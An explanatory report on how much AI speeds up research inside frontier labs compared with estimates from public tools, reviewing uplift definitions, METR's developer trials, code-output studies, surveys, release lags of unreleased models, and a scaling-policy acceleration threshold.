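# The gap between AI research speedup measured with public tools and speedup inside frontier labs

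## What uplift means and why outside estimates might be too low

Uplift is how many times as much work a person gets done with AI as without it, all else equal, so an uplift of 2 means twice the work. AI research uplift is the uplift that people who build AI systems get from using AI themselves. The frontier labs, the handful of companies that train the most capable models, use those models in their own research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides that research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. It also describes a possible feedback loop in which AI systems find improvements to AI software, and the better systems that result find more improvements.

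The speed of such a loop would depend partly on how large uplift is inside the labs. Outsiders have mostly had to guess the size of that uplift from publicly available products.

### Two programmers

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, runs a trial with experienced open-source programmers who volunteer to take part. According to a February update on the trial (METR, 2026), each programmer lists the jobs they intend to do on their own project, and METR randomly allows or forbids AI on each one. METR pays them $50 an hour and compares how long the jobs take with and without AI. When AI is allowed, they might use Claude Code or Codex, subscription products in which a model edits files and runs commands by itself.

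By August 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had trained a model it called Model 2, which was apparently stronger than Mythos 5, the best of its named models. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used both models "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release Model 2. A researcher there might have had a dozen copies of Model 2 working at once, one rewriting a data pipeline while the others ran variants of an experiment on the company's own chips.

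Even if the trial gives a good figure for the programmer, it is unclear how well that figure applies to the researcher. The two cases differ in the model, the number of agents, the computing power those agents use, the kind of work and the year.

### Task speedup, labour uplift and progress multiplier

Before comparing the two people it helps to settle what to compare, because "AI makes me five times faster" can mean several things.

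Task speedup is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. Trials measure task speedup because doing so only requires timing the tasks.

Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to think and work without AI to match their output with it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls this serial labour acceleration. Its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a choice in which the company can keep its AI, or give it up and have every employee do everything, including meetings, X times faster. The labour uplift is the X at which the company would have no preference. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, imagines each researcher inside a time warp, living through ten days for every day outside. That is worth much more than having ten times the staff, because ten people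 don't get ten times as much done as one.

The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they would at some baseline rate, so it depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose good ideas have become scarcer, and progress without AI assistance would now be half as fast as it used to be. If AI assistance restores the old pace, the multiplier is 2 relative to progress without AI assistance and 1 relative to the old pace.

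An example from METR (2026), in a May note on how people switch tasks once they have AI, shows how much these measures can differ for one person. In the example, scaled up here to a 40-hour week, the person spends 20 hours writing documents, at one hour each, and 20 hours on coding jobs, at five hours each, and so finishes 20 documents and 4 coding jobs. AI then cuts a coding job to one hour but doesn't speed up the documents.

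The task speedup on coding is 5. The old week's work now takes 24 hours instead of 40, a ratio of 1.67. But the person still works 40 hours, split evenly, and now produces 20 documents and 20 coding jobs. That would have taken 120 hours without AI, a ratio of 3. The labour uplift is between 1.67 and 3, depending on how much the extra code is worth. METR's example values a week's output by multiplying documents by coding jobs and taking the square root, so a lot of either is worth little without the other. By that measure, output rises from about 8.9 to 20, a labour uplift of 2.24. If everyone at a lab had this uplift, Redwood Research's rough conversion, which allows for the computing power that research also needs, would give a progress multiplier of about 1.4 relative to progress without AI.

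So the same person in the same week can honestly report 5, 3, 2.24 or 1.67, while the field moves 1.4 times as fast.

The ratio of 3 is probably the easiest to report by accident, because people look at what they did this week and ask how long it would have taken by hand, even though they would never have done some of it by hand. METR calls these Cadillac tasks. For example, a researcher who has an agent build an interactive dashboard saves a lot of time on something that may hardly matter to the project. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median reported change in speed was a factor of 3, but the median change in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question.

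Labs' own figures are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview, a model it did not release generally, mentioned a fourfold productivity uplift without making clear what that meant. Redwood Research guessed, with low confidence, that labour uplift at the company was about 1.55x. Both numbers could be right if the fourfold figure describes tasks that staff now choose because AI is good at them.

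### Three things people call "the gap"

A capability gap is how much better a lab's best internal model does at some kind of work than the best publicly available model. An uplift gap is how many times larger labour uplift is for a lab researcher than for a comparable person with public tools. An estimation error is the difference between an outsider's estimate of labour uplift inside a lab and the true value.

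A hypothetical example shows that one of these gaps can change without the others. Suppose public tools give outsiders a labour uplift of 2 and internal systems give lab researchers 3, so the uplift gap is a factor of 1.5. An outsider runs a trial but measures only 1.5, because the keenest AI users refuse to do half their work without AI and don't take part (METR reports this problem in its own later trial). Using that figure for the lab gives an estimate that is too low by a factor of 2, and only part of that error comes from the lab's unreleased models. A second outsider measures 2 correctly, guesses that insiders get 1.5 times as much, and arrives at 3. This estimate is correct, although the other two gaps haven't changed. A third outsider runs a survey, gets inflated answers that average 4, and overestimates the lab's uplift.

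A gap in capability between a lab's internal models and public ones also does not necessarily produce an equally large gap in uplift. Even without an unreleased model, a lab could get more uplift than outsiders by running more copies of a public model or by using a better scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory, instructions and other agents to work with.

### The argument, and where it could break

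The case for thinking that outside estimates are too low goes like this:

1. Researchers at frontier labs work with better AI systems than the public can use.
2. Better systems give more uplift.
3. Outside estimates of uplift rest on systems the public can use.
4. So outside estimates of uplift inside the labs are too low.

Labs do hold models back. Acharya and Delaney's *The Hidden AI Frontier* cites OpenAI, which launched GPT-5 in August 2025 while keeping for later a model that had reached gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition. But a held-back model supports premise 1 only if it is ahead of public models on the date in question, in skills that research uses. A lab that has just released its best model may have nothing better in house for a while. A model can also be far ahead at competition mathematics but no better at finding out why a training run crashed. The lead can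 also be modest. Axios reported that Anthropic saw a "noticeable improvement" from Model 2 on many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. If the lead is close to zero, and the lab has no advantage in scaffolds or computing power either, premise 1 fails.

Premise 2 holds only while the quality of the AI is what limits the work. In a recurring internal test at Anthropic, each new model tries to make training code run faster. Tom's Hardware gives the results as roughly 3 times the original speed for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for the unreleased Mythos Preview in April 2026. That seventeenfold increase does not imply a seventeenfold rise in labour uplift. In the example of the 40-hour week, if extra code is useless without a matching amount of writing, a coding speedup of 5 gives a labour uplift of 1.67. A speedup of 50 gives 1.96,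 and no coding tool can raise the uplift above 2. Real research is presumably less rigid, but Chan and colleagues identify similar limits in the shortage of computing power for experiments and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work. Where either is the limiting factor, a better model adds little uplift. They also note that current benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and are much less informative about how well AI can choose which idea to try next.

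Premise 3 does not hold when outsiders can see inside a lab, because their assessment no longer has to rest on released systems. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks with the company's internal performance data, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR still did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers of the public version have to take much of the assessment on trust.

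Outsiders can also work from numbers that labs publish. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic said its typical engineer merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. In a July note on researcher uplift at the company, METR (2026) inferred uplift from the amount of code and listed ways this could mislead. AI code may be more than twice as long as human code for the same function. Some of it may be low-stakes code that nobody would have written before, worth 5 to 20% as much as normal code. These serious problems would make the estimate too high, and they don't result from outsiders having only older models.

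The conclusion that outside estimates are too low requires two assumptions beyond the premises. The first is that outsiders made too little allowance, or none, for the labs' better systems. The second is that no error in the other direction cancels the shortfall. Self-reports are the obvious source of such an error. In METR's early-2025 trial, people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. A survey that asks ordinary users about speed could easily give a figure above the true labour uplift inside a lab, even if every lab researcher had a much better model than any of the respondents.

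### Why the size of the error matters

Some of the promises that AI companies have made about slowing down depend on how much AI is accelerating their work. The clearest example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The version in force from 8 July 2026 sets a threshold for automated research and development that the company can reach in either of two ways. One is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

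- Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The comparison is with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three model generations, without significant help from AI.
- It must be plausible that the doubling owes a substantial part to the automation of research or engineering, as opposed to more staff or more computing power, so that if the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

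"Double" here means two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a baseline year, for a combined factor of 9, so a year at double the rate would bring a factor of about 81. According to the policy, this differs from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling an input does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

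The July revision also established that Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if progress were steady or slowing, even if it were dramatically faster than it would be without AI. A progress multiplier of 2 against the AI-free rate is therefore not enough unless progress is also fast compared with the earlier rate.

Crossing the line does not automatically stop development or deployment. Under its policy, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it commits to delaying both as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it commits to matching them, and to delaying until it does. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause. Once the line is crossed,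 Anthropic must also get a full outside review of any risk report on such models that it publishes with significant redactions.

The company itself decides whether it has crossed the line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July 2026 already had. Outside estimates are one of the few checks on the company's decision, and a low estimate makes it easier to believe a company that says it has not crossed the line yet. Redwood Research estimates that progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI when labour uplift reaches about 5.3. An outsider who estimated labour uplift at half its true value at that point would put the progress multiplier at about 1.5 instead of 2.

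## What studies of released tools have found

In the first half of 2025, AI slowed down a group of experienced programmers who believed it was speeding them up. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported this result from METR's first trial. Earlier experiments had often used artificial exercises, such as writing a basic web server, and two of them found speedups of 21% and 56%. METR wanted real work, so it paid 16 open-source programmers $150 an hour to do jobs on their own projects. On average, they had worked on these projects for five years, and each project had 1.1 million lines of code.

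METR used the same design as the later trial described above, and asked the programmers to forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. Fixing the list of tasks before randomising matters because programmers using AI may write more lines or make more code changes without getting more done. The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When they could use AI, most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

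Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), a task speedup of about 0.84. The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts 38%.

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. A better model could fix some of these problems, and Becker and colleagues expected that more reliable models, or more inference compute, could speed up the same people on the same projects. The 19% slowdown therefore can't be used to estimate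 how AI affects programmers' speed now.

### Why the second trial probably came out too low

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers, 143 repositories (project codebases) and over 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had been in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some smaller and newer. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning programmers, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase, and by 4% for the new ones, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. The central estimates equal task speedups of 1.22 and 1.04, but both intervals include a slowdown.

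METR considers the data unreliable and its estimates a likely lower bound on the speedup. More people than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. The drop in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably added to the refusals. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

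Withholding a few tasks like that can greatly lower the measured speedup. Suppose a programmer has nine jobs that take two hours each by hand and 5% less with AI, plus one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. If they withhold the big job, the trial measures a task speedup of 1.05. Over all ten jobs, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 19.1, a speedup of 1.99. The 1.99 figure overstates the benefit if the programmer would never have spent 20 hours on the big job without AI.

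In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), the blogger TFD tried to adjust for the missing people and tasks. The reanalysis found a speedup of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where programmers expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the programmer who seemed to gain most. TFD also assumed that half the tasks and people were missing and that they resembled the high end of the sample, which gave a speedup of about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favoured a high figure, but the method can't account for missing tasks unlike any in the data, which probably include jobs that AI shortens from 20 hours to two.

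Other problems affected the tasks that people did submit. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed. The quality of some programmers' work differed depending on whether they could use AI. People who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long the first task had taken.

METR has considered randomising people instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for all of their work or none of it. This would give participants less reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more reason to refuse to join.

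### More code, but how much more software?

Researchers can also compare what people produce before and after they start using AI, which avoids asking anyone to give it up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 802 developers at one mid-sized software company, using data from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer merged per month. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code without limiting use. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

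Some of that increase may have had nothing to do with AI. To allow for this, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they took up AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. About 12% came as soon as people started using AI, and the rest came as they used it more. But developers chose when to start and how much to use it, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who hadn't adopted yet give average gains of about 14% and 18%, although these probably understate an effect that grows over time.

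The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed about the same. But each reviewer had twice as many pull requests to handle, and the share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%.

The most useful result for understanding the gap between public and internal models may be that He and colleagues couldn't tell how much a better model adds to output. Three new Claude models came out during their study, so they checked whether output jumped after each release. When they ran the same test on a made-up release date in August 2025, they found as large an effect as for the real ones. People were also using AI more every month, and even with 196,212 pull requests, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of better models from that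 of increased use.

AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. This is consistent with METR's first trial, in which AI slowed work on mature projects. Much of a lab's research code is presumably new, so a lab researcher might gain more than a maintainer of an old project, even with the same model.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) covers tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft from January to April 2026. Those who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. These engineers already had code completion, chat and an agent in their editors, so the 24% is a gain over older AI tools, not the total uplift from AI.

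More pull requests don't necessarily mean more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, between 2022 and 2026. It matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Code completion raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding unattended agents brought it to 180%.

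With all these tools together, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, made 2.5 times as many pull requests, worked on 1.5 times as many projects and put out 1.3 times as many releases. Uplift measured in lines of code was therefore about 13 times as high as uplift measured in releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as review. If AI multiplies one stage's output by A, and human effort at the next stage doesn't change, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

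(θ·A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is how strongly the next stage initially responds to having more to work with, and σ is how easily extra input from the previous stage can replace human effort. They estimate σ at 0.25, which means the input does not easily replace human effort and makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, for illustration, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and so does an unlimited amount.

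On these assumptions, a lab whose internal model writes code five times as fast as the public one would get only about 4% more output from the next stage. An internal model that could also take over reviewing would help more, because on the same assumptions AI has a larger effect when it enters closer to the final product. The calculation is probably too pessimistic in one respect, since people who spend less time writing code can spend more time checking it. Releases are also a poor measure of research output, because a research script may be useful even if it is run once and never released.

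### Feeling faster

People tend to report more uplift than researchers measure, but it's unclear how large the difference is with current tools. In METR's early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to the speedup that participants in METR's first trial believed they were getting at the time, although the trial measured a slowdown. The survey respondents may have been right about their own work, which was more varied.

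The survey shows other signs of exaggeration. Seven respondents gave answers of at least 10 on two or more questions about value. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have been more accurate because they knew about the first trial, or they may have overreacted to it. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the survey may have attracted people with unusual views about AI.

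People in the first trial overestimated their time savings by 40 percentage points, but subtracting 40 points seems too large a correction for some survey answers. Someone who reports a speedup of 3 thinks AI saves 67% of their time, and the subtraction leaves 27%, a speedup of 1.36. A reported speedup of 1.5 would become a slowdown, and it seems implausible that AI slows down everyone who gives that answer in 2026. The trial had 16 programmers and is the only study METR knows of that measured both perceived and actual speedup for the same people on the same measure. Surveys also give higher numbers than experiments partly because the surveys are newer and their respondents had better tools.

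Comparisons are also difficult because researchers mean many different things by productivity. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a literature review by Wittig and Mailach (2026), counted 187 measures of it, and a typical study used five.

### The few studies close to AI research

None of these trials randomised AI use among professional AI researchers. METR's survey included 71 researchers, but it relied on their own estimates.

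In February, METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff ran in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI. METR divided that estimate by the time each person spent, which it measured by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. The ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest ratio averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR concluded that trials which assign tasks one at a time may miss part of the benefit of running several agents.

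METR treats the ratios as a rough upper limit on uplift. The model's time estimates were usually higher than people's own. In a sample of eight pull requests from one employee, about 47% of the estimated hours were for work the employee wouldn't have done without AI. The transcripts also cover only part of the workday. In METR's example, a researcher who spends four hours coding at a ratio of 4 and four hours in meetings has a ratio of 2.5 for the day.

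Epoch AI, a research group, adapted this method to 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the second quarter of 2026, the contributors produced code that would have taken an engineer more than 24 hours without AI on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. This is also an upper limit on time saved. The contributors were building a coding product, which may be quite different from running experiments on new models. The pull requests also don't show whether any of them used unreleased models.

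*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) studied 59 computer science students, 11 of them doctoral students. Those who used coding agents were productive but understood their code less well than those who used chatbots, which made the code harder to extend later. A trial that measures only the time taken to finish the first task would not detect this. The problem may matter more in research than in ordinary programming, because a researcher who doesn't understand the code behind an experiment might also misread its result.

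| Study | People and work | AI tools | Period | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | 16 programmers, own mature open-source projects | Mainly Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet | Feb–Jun 2025 | Task time, randomised | 0.84x speed |
| METR, second trial | 57 programmers, own open-source projects | Own choice, including Claude Code and Codex | From Aug 2025 | Task time, randomised | 1.22x (returning), 1.04x (new) |
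| He and colleagues | 802 developers at one software company | Cursor, Claude Code | Jan 2024–Apr 2026 | Pull requests | 1.46x |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers | Claude Code, Copilot CLI | Jan–Apr 2026 | Merged pull requests | 1.24x, compared with older AI tools |
| Demirer and colleagues | Over 100,000 GitHub developers | Copilot, Claude, Codex | 2022–2026 | Commits; releases | 2.8x; 1.3x |
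| METR, survey | 349 technical workers | Own choice; half regularly used Claude Code | Feb–Apr 2026 | Self-reported speed; value | 3x; 1.4–2x |
| METR, transcripts | 7 METR technical staff | Claude Code | Jan 2026 | Estimated hours without AI ÷ hours spent | 1.5–13x |
| Epoch AI | 41 contributors to Codex | Not recorded | Apr 2025–Jun 2026 | Days with over 24 hours' worth of unassisted work | 2% rising to 8% |

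For released tools from late 2025 and early 2026, the choice of method alone can change the estimated speedup from 1.04 times to 3 times or more, so differences this large can arise without any unreleased model.

### Which errors would an internal model fix?

If METR repeated its second trial with the same people but gave them a lab's best internal model, the result would no longer be an underestimate caused by using a weaker model than the lab's. If the lab also supplied its own scaffolds and computing power, those differences would disappear too. The results also wouldn't be out of date, at least on the day they were published.

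The lab could also keep the model fixed for the length of the trial, which outsiders often can't do because companies update their products while a study is running. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem from interviews with 16 experts who had run, or were running, such studies.

Refusals would probably become more common, because people who won't give up Claude Code for $50 an hour would be even less willing to give up something better. The trial could then keep producing a task speedup of about 1.1 while the true figure rose, because the people and tasks that benefited most would keep dropping out. Members of the comparison group might also use AI when they weren't supposed to, another problem Paskov and colleagues describe. Inside a lab, where AI is part of most people's work, it may be hard even to define working without it.

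Which tasks a study counts would also matter more with a better model. In the 40-hour week adapted from METR's example, speeding up coding by a factor of 5 gave a ratio of 1.67 on the old tasks and 3 on the new ones. If the factor were 50 and the person still spent half the week coding, accurate timing could give a ratio of 1.96 on the old tasks or 25.5 on the new ones.

Self-reports depend on people guessing how they would have worked without AI, and counts of pull requests don't measure how much the code was worth. For surveys inside AI companies, METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers instead of individual staff.

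The repeated trial would also still measure open-source programmers rather than frontier lab researchers. A lab could fix that by studying its own researchers, even if they could use only public models.

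## How far ahead unreleased models are

By the time someone cites an outside study, the model in it is usually weaker than the ones lab researchers are using. Two delays cause this. The release lag is the time between a model's first serious use inside a lab and its public release. The study lag is the time between the collection of a study's data and the citation of its results.

The release lag and the study lag add up. Suppose a lab's staff start using a new model in January and the company releases it in April. Researchers run a trial with it that month, and a policy paper cites the result in October. By then lab staff have had the model for nine months, three from the release lag and six from the study lag. If the lab has kept improving its models, the ones its staff now use are nine months of progress ahead of the one in the trial.

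Study lags are easy to calculate. METR's survey of technical workers ended in April 2026, so by early December its data were more than seven months old, and the data from METR's first trial were almost a year and a half old. Release lags are harder to determine because labs often don't say when their staff started using a model.

### Models that labs held back

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company didn't expect to release a model that good at mathematics for several months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad*. GPT-5 came out in August without that ability. It also had a release lag, since OpenAI tested it extensively before launch, as Acharya and Delaney note.

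OpenAI's researchers may not have had months of extra help from the olympiad model. The blogger Willison (2025) quotes one who wrote that people at frontier labs usually know about new capabilities months before anyone else, but that this result was "brand new" and had surprised even many colleagues. Those colleagues probably hadn't been using the model for their work, so the release lag may have started after the announcement.

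Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview widely inside the company on 24 February 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests. Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would give access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity.

Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the general public. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those two models rates Mythos 5 modestly above Mythos Preview. The public therefore waited 15 weeks for a model as good as the one Anthropic's staff had been using since February. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in the meantime, but both were less capable than Mythos Preview, so a lab can release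 new models often and still be well ahead of the public.

For some AI research, the gap remained even after 9 June. Fable 5 has filters that detect requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the software for large training runs or designing AI chips. In Anthropic's own apps, these requests go to the latest Opus model instead, which was Opus 4.8 at launch. Anthropic expects the filters not to affect the vast majority of AI research. But an outside trial of the work most specific to frontier labs would have measured Opus 4.8, while Anthropic's staff presumably had Mythos 5 without the filters.

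OpenAI has repeatedly used unreleased models for research mathematics. In February 2026 it ran one on ten research-level problems, according to *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026). On 1 September it set another to work on the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous open questions. OpenAI had started training this model only four days earlier, but *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". By 5 September the model had solved one of the problems by proving that the equations for fluid flow can break down.

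That model was still unreleased nine weeks later, on 3 November, when Altman said it was the next GPT and would come out soon, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *奥特曼：攻下千禧难题的GPT，即将上线* (2026). OpenAI launched a new top model later that month, as announced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If GPT-6.2 Astra was the Navier–Stokes model, the release lag was about two and a half months. Otherwise, the lag had passed three months by early December and was still growing.

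GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that OpenAI also credits an unnamed internal model with six papers dated 4 December. OpenAI published with them a computer-checked proof that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false, because at least one space matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The papers use different arguments and make broader claims, including that there are infinitely many such spaces. Specialists have only begun to examine those claims. Either this was the Navier–Stokes model, perhaps after more training, or OpenAI had another unreleased model. In both cases, OpenAI was probably ahead of the public in mathematics within weeks of launching GPT-6.2 Astra.

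The Mythos models are better evidence of a lead in AI research itself, because Anthropic's staff used them for their ordinary work. Their work with Mythos 5 included investigating a way to steer a model's behaviour and improving the robustness of a system for testing AI agents.

### Why labs wait, and why they don't wait longer

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because it worried that general access would help attackers. The model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Anthropic's scaling policy didn't require the restriction.

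Safety work also delays public release more than internal use. Before giving Mythos Preview to its staff, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, which was more than it had done for any earlier model. Before releasing Fable 5, it built filters for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI development because it couldn't choose who would use the model. If staff can start after a day but the public has to wait for the filters, even a lab in a hurry will have some release lag.

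Some models are expensive to run. The researcher quoted by Willison wrote that the olympiad model thought for hours, whereas OpenAI's earlier o1 model had thought for seconds. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos costs about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests that it is about five times as large. A lab may have enough chips to run such a model for its own researchers long before it has enough to serve millions of customers.

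Commercial secrecy is another reason to keep a model unreleased. Once a model is public, rivals can train their own models on its answers (distillation). Fable 5 also has filters against this, but keeping a model in house is a surer protection. In a statement quoted on Redwood Research's blog, Altman described the olympiad model as an experiment with new research techniques that OpenAI would use in later models. A company has an obvious reason to keep competitors from studying such techniques early.

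Competition pushes labs to release models sooner. A lab earns nothing from customers on a model it doesn't release, and a rival may release something similar first. Anthropic made Fable 5's filters broad so that it could launch sooner, and planned to make them more precise afterwards. OpenAI started its Navier–Stokes project after hearing a rumour that someone else had solved two of the Millennium problems, and announced its result a week later, while the model was still in training. Publishing a proof doesn't give outsiders access to the model, but it shows that a lab is reluctant to withhold an achievement when others may be close.

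### The case for a small lead

*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, estimated that two of Anthropic's internal versions were only about three weeks ahead of public models. The estimate comes from a METR chart of scores on AECI, Anthropic's index of many benchmark results. The two versions, Model 2 and Model 3 Early, have the same dates on the chart as public models but score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. Scores were rising by about 29 points a year, so that lead equals about three weeks of progress.

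This is one reader's inference from two pairs of points. The chart has very wide error bars, and dprkay acknowledges that the patterns might be noise. But if the chart's Model 2 is the one Axios described, a small lead fits Anthropic's view that it was a noticeable but modest improvement.

A bigger problem is that the lead varies a lot by date. On 8 June 2026, Anthropic's staff had Mythos 5 and the public had Opus 4.8. On 9 June the public got Fable 5, and Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had trained. Apart from the filters and anything still in training, Anthropic's lead over the public fell to almost nothing. If the chart dates public models by their release, comparing an internal model with a public one of the same date may measure the lead when it is close to its smallest.

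An earlier reading of the same index gives a much larger lead. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its best public model was Opus 4.6. Todd estimated that Mythos Preview was ahead of Opus 4.6 by about six months of progress at Anthropic's earlier pace. But outside estimates on Epoch AI's version of the index, which also covers other companies' models, put Mythos Preview roughly on trend, so the jump may have been less unusual than it looked.

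Two other considerations make the lead smaller than the release lag suggests. The first version of a model that staff use is often unfinished. During the Navier–Stokes project, OpenAI switched its agents to a further trained version as soon as one was ready, and Anthropic's staff started with an early version of Mythos Preview. So the internal model of 24 February may have been somewhat worse than the finished one the public got 15 weeks later. The public can also use models from any company, so a lab that is three months ahead of its own released models may be only one month ahead of a competitor's.

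Sometimes a lab announces a model's result when it releases the model, so outsiders see no delay between the two. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem more than 50 years old, and timed the announcement to the model's full public release, as Scientific American reported. Staff had evidently used the model before then.

In 2026, the lead of unreleased models over public ones seems to have ranged from almost nothing just after a major release to three or four months just before one. Two months is a reasonable guess for a typical day, but it is based on very few models from two companies.

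### What a lead of a few months is worth

One way to convert a lead in months into capability is to compare the length of tasks that models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically need for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. METR timed people with relevant expertise on the tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models.

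*METR Time Horizons*, an article on METR's 2026 update to its estimates, puts the growth of time horizons at about tenfold a year, which works out at a doubling every 3.6 months. The figure is a rough one, since METR itself finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. If the pace is steady and internal models follow the same curve as public ones, a lead of L months multiplies the time horizon by

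2^(L/3.6).

A study lag works in the same way, so a study lag of S months makes the total factor 2^((L+S)/3.6). With a study lag of six months, the results are:

| Lead of internal models | Effect of the lead alone | With a six-month study lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 1.14x | 3.6x |
| 2 months | 1.5x | 4.7x |
| 4 months | 2.2x | 6.9x |

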